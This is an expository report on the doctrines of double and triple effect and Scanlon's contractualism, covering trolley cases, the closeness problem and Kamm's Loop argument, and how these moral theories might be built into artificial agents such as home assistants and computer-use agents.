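# Double effect, triple effect and Scanlon's contractualism as tests of what an artificial agent may do

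## What does it mean to ask whether an artificial agent's action is permissible?

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how machines ought to behave towards people and one another. One of its persistent problems is how to judge an action that does both good and harm. Philosophers have argued about such actions for centuries with human agents in mind, and researchers have since built three of their theories into programs. The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. The doctrine of triple effect is a revision of it by the contemporary philosopher Frances Kamm. Contractualism here means T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. Saptawijaya and Pereira draw on all three in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*. In this report, an artificial agent is any program or robot that chooses among actions, from a home assistant to a language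 model operating someone's computer.

The actions in question can be ordinary. Suppose a home assistant is talking to one member of a couple and knows that the other has secretly smoked a cigarette. Telling the partner would expose something the smoker wanted to keep private, but keeping quiet would leave the partner making choices without a relevant fact. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026), which introduces the case, counts withholding the fact as a harm to the partner's autonomy. Software agents face the same difficulty when they repair damage. An agent that takes a server offline to stop a data leak helps some people but cuts off others. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) instructs evaluators comparing two agents to look for new harms caused by the repair itself, such as downtime or legal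 risk.

### Permissibility, optimality and blame

An action is permissible if it is not wrong to do. A permissible action need not be the best one available, and an action can be better than the alternative but still impermissible. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, imagines a surgeon who once poisoned five patients for their money and now repents. He can save them only by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. If he refrains, he will have murdered five people, which is surely worse than killing one. Thomson holds that he still may not operate, so on her view ranking acts from worse to better does not settle which of them an agent may do.

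The point matters for machines because engineers often build them to maximise a number. Such an agent has a way to decide which act is best, but not whether that act is wrong, unless someone has built permissibility into the score.

Whether an act is permissible is a separate question from whether the agent is to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* recounts Scanlon's example of a doctor whose dying patient is in great pain and wants a drug that will end both the pain and the patient's life. If the doctor gives the drug in the hope of an inheritance, Scanlon thinks this reflects badly on the doctor but does not make the act any less permissible. Many defenders of double effect would dispute that the act is permissible, since they think a doctor may never aim at a patient's death, but they too can judge the act separately from the person.

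It is hard to avoid separating permissibility from blame when the agent is artificial. For Scanlon, blame responds to what an action shows about someone's attitudes towards others, and it is far from clear that a home assistant has such attitudes. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) takes the practical view that today's systems are not full moral agents, so the developer or deployer is responsible for making sure that the systems' reasoning is ethical. Any blame for a machine's impermissible action would then fall on a person.

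### Three trolley cases

Most of the argument about harmful but useful actions uses a handful of invented cases. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer it from one track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man is on the other. Thomson made the person choosing a passer-by instead of the driver, and then varied the layout of the track.

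In Bystander, the trolley's brakes have failed, the driver has fainted, and five workmen on the line ahead cannot get clear. A passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman. If the passer-by does nothing, the five die.

In Footbridge, which Thomson called Fat Man, the passer-by is standing on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man. The only way to save the five is to push the man off the bridge into the trolley's path. The trolley would kill him, and his body would stop it.

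Loop has the same switch and side track, but the side track curves round and rejoins the main line, so a trolley taking it would reach the five from the other direction if nothing stopped it. One heavy workman is on the loop, and the trolley hits him, kills him and stops. If he were not there, throwing the switch would save nobody.

In 1985 Thomson held that the passer-by in Bystander may turn the trolley but is not morally required to. Everyone she asked about Footbridge said that the shove would be wrong. She admitted that some people feel more uneasy about Loop than about Bystander, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, so she concluded that the passer-by may turn the trolley there too. These verdicts are only common starting points, and by 2008 Thomson had changed her mind about Bystander.

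She also offered a test of whether the passer-by uses the one to save the five, which is to imagine that the one vanishes just before the passer-by acts. The rescue would still work in Bystander, but it would fail in Footbridge and Loop. Loop is awkward because it looks like Bystander, but the rescue works the way it does in Footbridge.

### Ends, means and side effects

One person dies and five live in every version, so the number of deaths cannot explain why people judge the cases differently. The usual explanation is based on how the death is related to the rescue. The agent's end is its goal, here the survival of the five. A means is an effect the agent brings about in order to produce the end, such as the collision between the trolley and the heavy man in Footbridge. A side effect is an effect the agent foresees but does not aim at as an end or a means, such as the workman's death in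 Bystander.

In Foot's strict sense, people intend their ends and their means, and merely foresee the other consequences they expect. A person can regret a means and still intend it. Foot illustrates the difference by asking what would happen if the victim survived. If the lone man on the tram track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and escaped death, the driver would not go on to kill him. But if a judge planned to calm a murderous mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed, and the hanging failed, the judge would have to find another way to kill him, because the plan depends on the man's death.

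Causing a harm that an agent foresees but does not intend can be as bad as murder. Foot recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They did not want anyone to die, but she counts them as murderers, along with imagined gravediggers who pass the oil around to get more business.

Deciding whether a harm is a means requires working out what causes what. The simplest tool is the but-for test, which lawyers use routinely: X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. In *Barnett v. Chelsea & Kensington Hospital*, which the UBC Wiki's *Torts/Causation in fact* summarises, a man with arsenic poisoning died after hospital staff turned him away. The court found that even if the staff had admitted him, they would probably not have diagnosed and treated him in time to save him. The hospital had been careless, but it was not liable because its carelessness did not cause his death.

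A program can run this test on a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how the value of each depends on the others. In the version Dennis and Fisher describe, the program checks that X and Y are both true, switches X to false, and recalculates Y. If X is a consequence of something else, the program also deletes the rule that normally sets X, which would otherwise switch X back to true. If Y is now false, X was a cause of Y.

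The test gives the answers one would hope for in the trolley cases, up to a point. If the programmer deletes the collision with the workman in Bystander, the five still live, but if the programmer deletes the collision in Footbridge or Loop, they die. The trouble comes if the programmer deletes the heavy man's *death* and leaves the collision in place. The five then live, and a program that applies the test literally will classify his death as a side effect of pushing him in front of a trolley. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. It is hard to say when a harm is so closely tied to an intended means that it counts as intended too. The cigarette case has a version of this problem, because the partner's finding out is both the good that the assistant would be aiming at and the smoker's loss of privacy.

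### What each theory needs to know

The doctrine of double effect holds that an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good when it may not cause the same harm as a means to that good. On the usual reading, it permits turning the trolley in Bystander and forbids the shove in Footbridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* stresses that an unintended harm is permissible only if the good is important enough to justify it. Applying the doctrine therefore requires knowing the causes at work, the agent's intentions and the value of the outcomes.

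Someone has to write all of this down for a machine. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that must respond to a fire at night. Its programmers specify that people can see if it is daylight or the lights are on, and that the intended result of an evacuation attempt is that people leave the house. The doctrine doesn't supply numerical values, so the programmers also assign 10 to people being safe and −1 to having the lights on, because the lights use electricity.

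Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is a response to Loop, where the rescue depends on the collision and double effect therefore seems to forbid throwing the switch. Kamm distinguishes acting in order that a harm occur from acting because it will occur, and argues that the passer-by in Loop does only the latter. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, doubts that the distinction fits the case, or that it would matter morally if it did. Applying triple effect requires more information than applying double effect, including the agent's reasons and the part the harm played in them. Triple effect might permit one passer-by to throw the switch and forbid another who holds the same beliefs about the track, so even a fully detailed model of the track would not be enough to tell which of them may act.

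According to Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Anyone applying the theory compares objections one person at a time, and in general does not let many small complaints add up to outweigh a single grave one. They must consider the objections of everyone affected, including those nobody has voiced, because the test is what people *could* reasonably reject. In the home assistant case, they would weigh the smoker's objection to a principle that lets household devices pass on secrets against the partner's objection to one that lets them withhold relevant facts. Scanlon denies that intention bears directly on permissibility, so obscurity about the assistant's motives is less of a problem, but applying the test still requires finding out what the smoker and the partner have at stake.

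### Where a theory can sit in a machine

An airliner's autopilot lands its passengers safely because engineers designed it to, and nothing inside it represents right or wrong. The philosopher James Moor called such machines implicit ethical agents. Explicit ethical agents use ethical knowledge or reasoning to make decisions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 machines that take explicit account of ethical considerations. Some apply a theory that a programmer wrote in. Others learn from data how to behave, and hybrids combine the two, for example by learning the values of outcomes and feeding them to a fixed theory.

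Language models belong partly to each of these categories. Their behaviour comes from training, yet a model can write a competent paragraph on double effect before it acts. Whether the paragraph influences the action has to be tested.

A moral theory can be used to guide an artificial agent in at least three ways. It can be a decision rule that the agent applies to its options before choosing, an outside check that a separate program runs on the agent's proposed actions, or a training aim that developers use to select or rewrite the examples the agent learns from. In the last case, the agent need not consult the theory when it acts.

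Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, designed a system that engineers can use to build an agent from scratch or add as a layer on top of an existing one. The existing agent can be of any design, including a neural network, as long as it exposes a few parameters. This requirement is hard to meet because the conditions to check include what the agent intends, and a neural network's intentions are not labelled.

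*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes contractualist agreement as the ideal for training, with less demanding approximations when time and computing power are short. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt at something similar with broader moral theories. The researchers wrote four "constitutions", or statements of principle, including one based on Kant that rules out treating people merely as instruments of others' goals. They had a large language model revise answers to harmful requests in line with each constitution, then trained copies of a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, on the results. Each copy was trained on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. When asked whether various moral statements were things they would say, the copies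 tended to endorse the outlook they had been trained on. This suggests that a modest amount of training can instil a recognisable moral outlook, at least in a small model, although endorsing a statement about moral rules is much easier than telling a means from a side effect in an unfamiliar case.

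## When does the doctrine of double effect allow a harm?

### From self-defence to four conditions

The doctrine began as an answer to a question about killing in self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill an attacker to save his own life. Aquinas replied in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Someone who fights off an attacker may save his own life and also kill the attacker. For Aquinas, an act takes its moral character from what the agent intends, so a defender who aims only to stay alive does no wrong, provided that he uses no more violence than he needs. Aquinas let only soldiers and officers of the law aim at an attacker's death, and only for the common good. He held that even they sin if they act out of personal hatred.

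Whether this is already the modern doctrine depends on what Aquinas meant by "intend". If the word covers only a person's ultimate goal, he let a defender kill as a means of surviving, which the modern doctrine forbids. Vicente Alonso defended that reading in a 1937 dissertation. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan disagreed in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), pointing out that Aquinas also speaks of soldiers who "intend" to kill for the common good. Those soldiers kill as a means, so the verb must cover means too. Weiss (2017) raises a different doubt, that Aquinas's wider views rule out causing the death of innocent people even when the agent merely foresees it. The person who dies in Aquinas's example is, after all, an attacker.

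Later theologians developed most of the doctrine. Early in the sixteenth century, Cardinal Cajetan said explicitly that people intend their means as well as their ends. He compared the attacker's death to the weakness that a medicine causes in a patient. The doctor intends the cure and the medicine, but not the weakness. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, one of a group of theologians at Salamanca, gave an account general enough for all of moral theology in a discussion of illicit sexual pleasure. The Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury included a compact version in a textbook in 1850. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning*, argues that the doctrine changed in character between Aquinas and textbooks like Gury's.

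Philosophers still quote Mangan's formulation. A person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions at once:

1. **The act condition:** the action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. **The intention condition:** the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. **The means condition:** the bad effect is not what produces the good one.
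4. **The proportionality condition:** the agent has a serious enough reason for letting the bad effect happen.

The theologian Francis Connell gives a similar list in his *New Catholic Encyclopedia* entry, *Double Effect, Principle of* (1967). He adds to the intention condition that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. His means condition requires the good effect to follow from the action at least as immediately as the bad one in the chain of causes, though the bad effect may come first in time.

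### What each condition excludes

The act condition rules out actions that are wrong whatever their effects. Suppose a nurse forges a prescription to get medicine for one patient, and the pharmacy then runs short for others. If forgery is wrong in itself, the nurse's good aim does not excuse it, however mild the shortage. It is unclear, though, what counts as "the action itself". Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, notes that an action described only as bodily movements is always morally neutral, so the condition would exclude nothing. He therefore takes "the action itself" to be the action as the agent intends it, which in the nurse's case is forging a signature, not just moving a pen.

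A person fails the intention condition if they want the harm for its own sake, even if what they do would otherwise be acceptable. Connell's example is a censor who may read obscene books for his job but may not deliberately enjoy the thoughts they cause. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory partly because he wants the family next door dead also fails this condition, though he meets the means condition because their deaths do nothing to destroy the factory.

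The means condition rules out harms that an agent needs in order to achieve a good end, even if the agent hates them. Connell uses it to distinguish two operations on a pregnant woman. He permits a surgeon to remove a cancerous womb, although the fetus will die, because removing the cancer is what saves her. If she has heart disease that the pregnancy is making worse, he forbids an abortion, because her relief would come through the abortion. Connell suspects that even Aquinas's own case of self-defence fails this condition, since the defender seems to survive by killing the attacker.

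The means condition may be redundant, because if people intend their means, anyone who harms as a means has already failed the intention condition. One way to keep both conditions is to base the means condition on what actually causes what, regardless of anyone's plans. In Roughley's example, a pilot bombs a munitions depot, expecting the loss of the weapons to end the war and accepting that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths. On the causal reading, the raid was impermissible because those deaths brought about the surrender, and it would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. Roughley thinks this absurd and would drop the means condition. Anyone who keeps it should apply it to the agent's plan, so a program would need to represent both how the agent expects its action to work and how the world actually works.

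The proportionality condition excludes harms that are too serious for the good at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may sincerely want only to stop the pain, and the death may play no part in stopping it, but relieving that pain does not justify causing a death. Aquinas's limit concerned how much force the defender used. Later writers wanted to weigh the good against the bad, and tried to say what should count. Gury required a stronger reason for acting when the harm is more probable, when the action is closer to it in the chain of causes, and when the agent has less right to act. Connell gave more weight to effects on society than to effects on one person, and more to certain effects than to probable ones.

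None of them offered a scale. Domingo de Santa Teresa thought it impossible to give more specific general rules and sent his readers to specialists. Mangan, a supporter of the doctrine, warned that it is no "mathematical formula" and admitted that moralists often reach opposite conclusions about identical cases, which is discouraging for a programmer.

Many writers now add that the agent must keep the harm as small as possible. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take extra risks, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. This demand is separate from proportionality. Suppose that destroying a factory is important enough to justify the ten civilian deaths a daytime raid would cause. A night raid would kill only two civilians but put the aircrew in more danger. The daytime raid is proportionate, but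 on Walzer's view it is still wrong if the crew could reasonably accept the added danger. Connell's proviso is weaker, because it covers only goods the agent can get without any bad effect. Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, include the stronger demand in the doctrine itself. Their version concerns cases where the harm is the smallest that will achieve the good.

### Absolute and non-absolute versions

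In traditional Catholic teaching, no good can justify intentionally killing an innocent person. Secular defenders of the doctrine usually hold only that a harm needs a stronger justification when the agent causes it as a means than when the agent causes it as a side effect. Both views rule out the push in Footbridge. But an absolutist would forbid it even to save five million people, while a secular defender can allow it if it would save enough people.

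Roughley treats absolutism as an unstated assumption of the four conditions. He explains that absolutists find the doctrine useful because, if causing a death were always forbidden, people would often face situations in which every option was forbidden. Treating some deaths as side effects can leave them a permissible option. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, an absolutist, defended the doctrine but denied that it permits anyone to turn the trolley in Bystander.

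Neither version forbids all intended harm. A surgeon amputates a leg to save a life, and a dentist prods a tooth to find out where it hurts. Both use harm as a means, and nobody thinks they do wrong. An absolutist can reply that the prohibition covers only certain grave acts, above all killing the innocent. A secular defender has to say how much more justification an intended harm requires than a foreseen one, and the secular formulations don't specify this. A program that weighed harms numerically would need a value for it.

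### Two bombers and a dose of morphine

The standard test of the doctrine compares two wartime pilots. The terror bomber attacks a city so that civilian deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die. Both raids kill the same number of people, and the deaths are equally certain.

Suppose the war is just and bombing military targets is not wrong in itself. The tactical bomber intends to destroy the target, and destroying it would help just as much if the houses around it were empty. Connell permits the raid if the military gain is large compared with the number of deaths. He condemns the terror bomber's raid under the means condition, because that bomber intends the deaths to bring about the surrender.

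The tactical bomber must meet other conditions besides not intending the deaths, though these are often overlooked. The good must outweigh the harm, so he may not flatten a town to destroy one truck. He must also take whatever care he can to spare people. The customary rules of war, as the International Committee of the Red Cross lists them, require feasible precautions and, unless circumstances prevent it, an advance warning to civilians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers' examples never mention a duty to warn.

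In a medical example, one doctor gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine to relieve severe pain, foreseeing that it will shorten the patient's life. Another gives the same dose in order to shorten the patient's life. The doctrine permits only the first injection. The relief comes from the drug rather than the death, so the first doctor's plan would still have worked if the patient had unexpectedly lived.

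However, the premise that pain-relieving doses of morphine hasten death is mostly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2003 review by Sykes and Thorns and a 1998 survey by Susan Anderson Fohr, which found that opioids rarely depress breathing when doctors use them properly. Palliative care specialists do not expect good pain relief to hasten death. Doctors and families who believe the myth may leave patients in pain. The morphine case works as a thought experiment, but an AI medical assistant that took it as fact would see a moral dilemma in what is usually only a question of dosage.

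Terminal sedation is a harder case. When nothing else controls a dying patient's suffering, doctors may sedate the patient into unconsciousness and provide no artificial food or fluids. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), Chief Justice William Rehnquist of the US Supreme Court appealed to double effect to justify the practice. Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock objected that year that doctors in these cases withdraw life-prolonging treatment intending to hasten death. If so, the doctrine forbids the practice that Rehnquist used it to defend. A patient who wishes to die sooner may also not regard an earlier death as a harm, in which case there is no harm for the doctrine to permit or forbid.

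### The problem of closeness

The bomber cases are less clear than they look. In his lectures *Morality and Consequences* (1980), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, supposes that the civilians have survived in deep shelters without their government knowing. The government surrenders anyway, so the bomber has everything he wanted and no need to try again. By Foot's test, he therefore merely foresees the deaths.

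Few people can take this excuse seriously. Foot had already ridiculed similar reasoning with the case of cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit. Suppose they used dynamite on him and said they never meant to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this plea, though she admitted they would have trouble saying where to draw the line.

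One reply to Bennett is that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, observes that the bomber could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs. He chose killing, so killing is one of his means. This seems right about Bennett's case, but Delaney discusses a harder one, which he credits to Mark Johnston. The enemy leaders are in a fortress where their only information comes from video screens that show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. An attacker detonates the weapons, and the leaders surrender when they see this on the screens. The detonations alone create the appearance of death, so the actual deaths play no part in causing the surrender, yet the attack looks like terror bombing.

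Supporters of the doctrine could stipulate that an agent intends any harm that is close enough to the intended means. McMahan objects with the case of a person whose only defence against a killer is a flame-thrower at short range. A follower of Aquinas wants to say that this person intends to stop the attacker and merely foresees his death. But burning a man to death is at least as close to stopping him as killing civilians is to making them look dead. A standard strict enough to condemn the terror bomber may therefore condemn the defender as well.

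### Quinn's answer

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tried to avoid the question of closeness by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victim, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and that involvement contributes to their harm. In indirect agency, either the agent intends no such involvement or the involvement does not contribute to the harm. Harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, although a large enough benefit can provide that justification.

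Even if the terror bomber does not need the civilians dead, he wants his bombs to hit them, and that is enough to make his agency direct. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians. Quinn thinks this difference matters for a roughly Kantian reason. Besides causing harm, the direct agent presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes, which is itself an insult.

This definition seems too broad. A court that summons someone for jury duty deliberately involves that person and restricts their freedom. Quinn therefore limited the doctrine to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended. McMahan objects with the case of a nephew who stands to inherit his uncle's fortune. The nephew sends his uncle out in a storm to close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him, and against odds of a million to one it does. Asking someone to close car windows violates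 no right, so Quinn's version does not apply to the nephew, even though one would expect double effect to condemn his plan.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, raise another objection to Quinn's definition. A bomb in a box is about to go off next to some valuable books. In one version, people who know about the bomb ask Mary, who doesn't, to carry the box away, foreseeing that it will probably kill her. In another, they carry the box to the far end of the library themselves and leave it on the table where she is working. In both versions, Mary dies and the books survive. The request is direct agency because the plan uses her to move the bomb. Leaving the box beside her is indirect agency because the plan would work equally well if she weren't there. Quinn's account therefore makes leaving the box easier to justify than the request, which is hard to believe.

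A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades raises a different problem. Defenders of double effect have traditionally held that his death is a foreseen side effect of shielding the others. But he deliberately uses his body to absorb the blast, which is direct agency on Quinn's definition. The philosopher Shelly Kagan adds that if someone else had shoved the soldier onto the grenade, everyone would say that the shover intended the harm as a means. The soldier's own plan has the same structure, so if he acts permissibly, the reason can't be that his death is a side effect.

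The natural response is that the soldier consents. Quinn's restriction to acts that violate rights allows this response, since a man who offers his own body violates nobody's rights. This seems to explain well why the soldier may jump and nobody may push him. But the explanation relies on consent and rights, and a theory that already included those could permit the soldier's act without double effect.

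### Judging what a plan accomplishes

Pruss (2006) offers a rival answer in *Plans and their Accomplishment*. Its best argument is a case in which a rich and truthful eccentric promises to save a million lives through famine relief if you sneak into his zoo and kill the first mammal you see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. You shoot him and explain afterwards that you intended only to kill a mammal, since his being human made no difference to your plan. Pruss thinks this could be an accurate report of your intention, and concludes that intention is the wrong thing to look at.

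Pruss proposes judging a plan by what it accomplishes when it succeeds, however the agent describes it. The death of the mammal and the death of the zookeeper are the same event, so a plan that accomplishes one accomplishes the other. In Footbridge, the plan strictly requires that the man's body absorb the trolley's energy, which causes his death but is a different event. Pruss therefore also objects that the plan accomplishes a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. In Bystander, the plan accomplishes only that the trolley takes the side track, which is dangerous only because someone happens to be there. The objection does not apply to the soldier in the grenade case, because he puts himself in danger willingly.

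This removes the most annoying feature of the closeness problem, that an agent seems able to escape blame by describing its aims narrowly. But moral verdicts now depend on which events are identical to each other, and Pruss does not settle how to tell one accomplishment from another. He also says only that endangering someone without consent is *typically* wrong, so the cases that trouble Quinn's account would still require judgement.

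Delaney keeps intention at the centre. He suggests that some effects are so tightly linked that a rational person can't intend one without the other, so nobody can intend to detonate a nuclear weapon over a town without also intending to kill the people in it. To judge how tight the link must be, he falls back on what he calls "felt closeness", and he knows of nobody who has replaced it with a precise standard. More recent work has not settled how tight the link must be. In *The Closeness Problem* (2021), Stuchlik sets out to defend double effect but still describes a criterion of closeness as extremely difficult to specify. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* concludes that the strongest form of the closeness objection is an unsolved dilemma.

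A precise standard would still leave disputes about Loop, where the rescue depends on hitting someone but many people still permit it, and about whether intention matters to permissibility, which McMahan (2009) says philosophers no longer agree on. Without such a standard, it is tempting to do what Delaney calls "backsolving", which means deciding which acts are wrong, then sorting their effects into intended and merely foreseen so that the doctrine gives the desired verdict. People may do this without noticing, since they more readily call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. Writing a closeness rule into a program would at least force someone to commit to the rule before seeing every case, though a programmer who keeps adjusting the rule until all the verdicts look right is also backsolving.

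## What does the doctrine of triple effect change?

Double effect seems to forbid throwing the switch in Loop, because the rescue depends on hitting the heavy workman. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw it, so she concluded that philosophers should give up double effect. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, reports that most moral philosophers who have given an opinion agree with her that throwing the switch is permissible, though the public is more evenly split.

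In Thomson's layout, the five also protect the workman, because without them the trolley would run round the loop the other way and hit him from behind. Michael Costa argued in 1987 that this partly explains why throwing the switch seems permissible. Otsuka and Liao both remove this feature by stipulating that, without the five, the trolley would roll harmlessly down the main line.

Frances Kamm tried to keep the verdict on Loop by denying that the passer-by has to intend the collision. She argued in a 2000 paper that rational people do not always intend the means to their ends, and developed the idea in her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007). According to Brand-Ballard's review of the book, she finds every version of double effect indefensible and offers triple effect as its successor. Otsuka points out that she has reservations about triple effect too.

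### The party and its three effects

Kamm illustrates the doctrine with a host who wants to give a party to have fun with his friends. He knows that the party will leave a big mess, and he would not give it if he had to clean up alone. But he also knows that his friends will feel indebted to him, which is mildly unpleasant, and that this will make them help, so he gives the party.

The host intends the fun and merely foresees the mess. He would call the party off if his friends weren't going to feel indebted, so their indebtedness matters to his decision in a way that an ordinary by-product does not. Kamm says he gives the party *because* his friends will feel indebted, but not *in order that* they will. Double effect has only two categories, intended and merely foreseen, and triple effect adds a third for effects like this one.

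The doctrine built on this distinction lets an agent cause a lesser evil for the sake of a greater good, provided that the agent doesn't intend the evil. The agent may still refuse to act unless the evil will occur. The agent doesn't have to intend the greater good, only expect to cause it. Kamm uses "evil" to cover both the harm and any involvement that leads to it, so an agent who intended the collision can't satisfy the doctrine by claiming not to have intended the death.

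This contradicts a principle philosophers had mostly taken for granted, that a rational person who pursues an end intends whatever they know to be necessary for it. Elizabeth Anscombe thought it nonsense to pretend otherwise. Kamm offers a counterexample in a footnote. Suppose I am carrying in a tray of dessert on which you have put a corkscrew, and I need a corkscrew to open some wine. I know this one will arrive with the dessert, so I can rely on it without intending to bring it. I might even refuse to make the slightest extra effort to fetch one. It seems right that people can count on a side effect without aiming at it, but it is harder to show that the passer-by in Loop is doing the same.

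### From the party to the loop

In Liao's reconstruction of Kamm's argument about Loop, the trolley is at first heading for the five from the front. Throwing the switch removes that threat but creates a new one, because the trolley will now come round towards them from behind. The collision with the workman removes the new threat. The threat from behind corresponds to the mess, and the collision to the friends' indebtedness. The passer-by throws the switch in order to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, and because the workman's body will keep it from coming back.

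Kamm also explains this using primary and secondary reasons. The host's primary reason for giving the party is to have fun. The mess would defeat that reason, but the friends' help defeats that defeater and leaves the primary reason intact. This does not mean that defeating the defeater was one of the host's goals.

In a variant called Extra Push, an ordinary push would get the trolley away from the five, but it would then jump over the workman and loop back towards them. A harder push would make it hit him. Because the extra force serves only to cause the collision, Kamm thinks that an agent who adds it intends the collision and acts wrongly. On this view, two people could kill the same man and save the same five, and one of them would have acted impermissibly only because the trolley needed a harder push.

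### Does the passer-by intend the collision?

A common way to find out whether someone intends an effect is to ask whether they would still act if the effect were not going to happen. The passer-by would leave the switch alone if the workman were absent, so by this counterfactual test she intends to hit him. But the host would also cancel the party if his friends were not going to feel indebted, and he doesn't intend their indebtedness. Kamm concludes that the test is unreliable, since an effect can be a condition of acting without being an aim. This part of her argument is convincing, whatever one thinks of Loop. It also means that we can't reliably infer an agent's intentions just by taking the harm away and seeing whether the agent still acts.

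Kamm prefers an account of intention that she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. On her reading of Bratman, a person who intends an effect will:

1. look for means of bringing it about;
2. try another way if the first one fails;
3. avoid forming other intentions that conflict with it.

A terror bomber works out how to reach the civilians, sends another raid if the bombs miss, and won't order an evacuation. Kamm argues that the passer-by in Loop need not do anything like this. She notices that turning the trolley away will also hit the workman, but she hasn't been looking for ways to hit him. She need not be willing to add the extra push if the trolley is going to miss him. After throwing the switch, she can consistently try to drag him off the track.

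Liao thinks that requiring an agent to look for means and to try again is too strong a test of intention. At a party, a guest's mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts. The enemy doesn't know that he is deathly allergic to nuts, but the guest does, and passes the tray. The guest did not search for a way to kill, since good manners required him to pass the nuts anyway, and he will not try anything else if the enemy decides not to eat them. He still intends to kill. Liao is right that people can intend a harm opportunistically, with no search and no backup plan. Kamm could reply that the passer-by has a serious purpose in throwing the switch besides the collision, while the guest's good manners are only a pretext. But her argument would then rest on that other purpose and not on Bratman's marks of intention.

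The attempted rescue is better evidence for Kamm's view. Kamm imagines the passer-by reasoning that if she fails to save the workman, the five will live, and if she succeeds, they will be no worse off than before and will at least have had a chance. *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics* (Kamm 2008) reports that Otsuka agreed in correspondence that Kamm could still use this test against his view that the passer-by intends the collision.

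However, the plan makes sense only if the rescue is likely to fail. A passer-by who was sure she could get the workman out in time would have no reason to throw the switch, because the trolley would then kill the five anyway. She has to sincerely try to save him while relying on her attempt to fail. That may be psychologically possible, but it isn't a clear case of acting without intending the collision.

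### Is Loop really like the party?

The host's fun is worth having in itself, and it is easy to believe that his friends' indebtedness only keeps the mess from spoiling it. Liao doubts that the passer-by in Loop has a comparable aim. The trolley would kill the five whether it hit them from the front or from behind, and it might even reach them sooner from behind. The passer-by's end must surely be to stop it from hitting them at all, and the collision with the one person is a means to that end.

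Kamm uses a case called Wagon to argue that Loop involves two separate threats. In Wagon, the diverted trolley stops on the side track, on a button that sets a wagon moving round the loop towards the five. The wagon hits one person and stops. Kamm thinks that Wagon and Loop are morally the same, so a second threat does not require a second vehicle. Liao replies that the similarity could equally show that a second vehicle does not make a second threat.

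Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, objects that the collision in Loop has no danger to defeat, because the five are in no danger from behind as long as the workman is on the track. If the passer-by had overlooked him and then noticed him, she would learn that the danger she feared did not exist. The mess at the party, by contrast, is real until someone cleans it up. Pruss admits that this does not prove that the passer-by intends the collision, but he shares Liao's doubt that preventing a hit from the front is a worthwhile aim. In a 2011 post he had suggested a dilemma. Either the passer-by intends the workman's body to absorb the trolley's energy, or she intends only to give the five slightly longer to live or slightly better odds, which treats the workman's death as trivial.

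Otsuka accepts Kamm's account of the party because nobody does something in order to repair the damage that the same act will cause. But he points out that turning the trolley in Loop neither removes nor reduces the danger to the five, if one ignores the collision. His own case, Six Behind One, is closer to the party. Six more people stand behind the one man on the side track, and his body will stop the trolley before it reaches them. The passer-by would not turn the trolley if the man were absent, since she would then be killing six people to save five. But the turn itself saves the five, and the man's body only prevents the deaths of the six. Otsuka holds that she doesn't intend to hit him. If he is right, Kamm's distinction is real, but it applies to Six Behind One and not to Loop.

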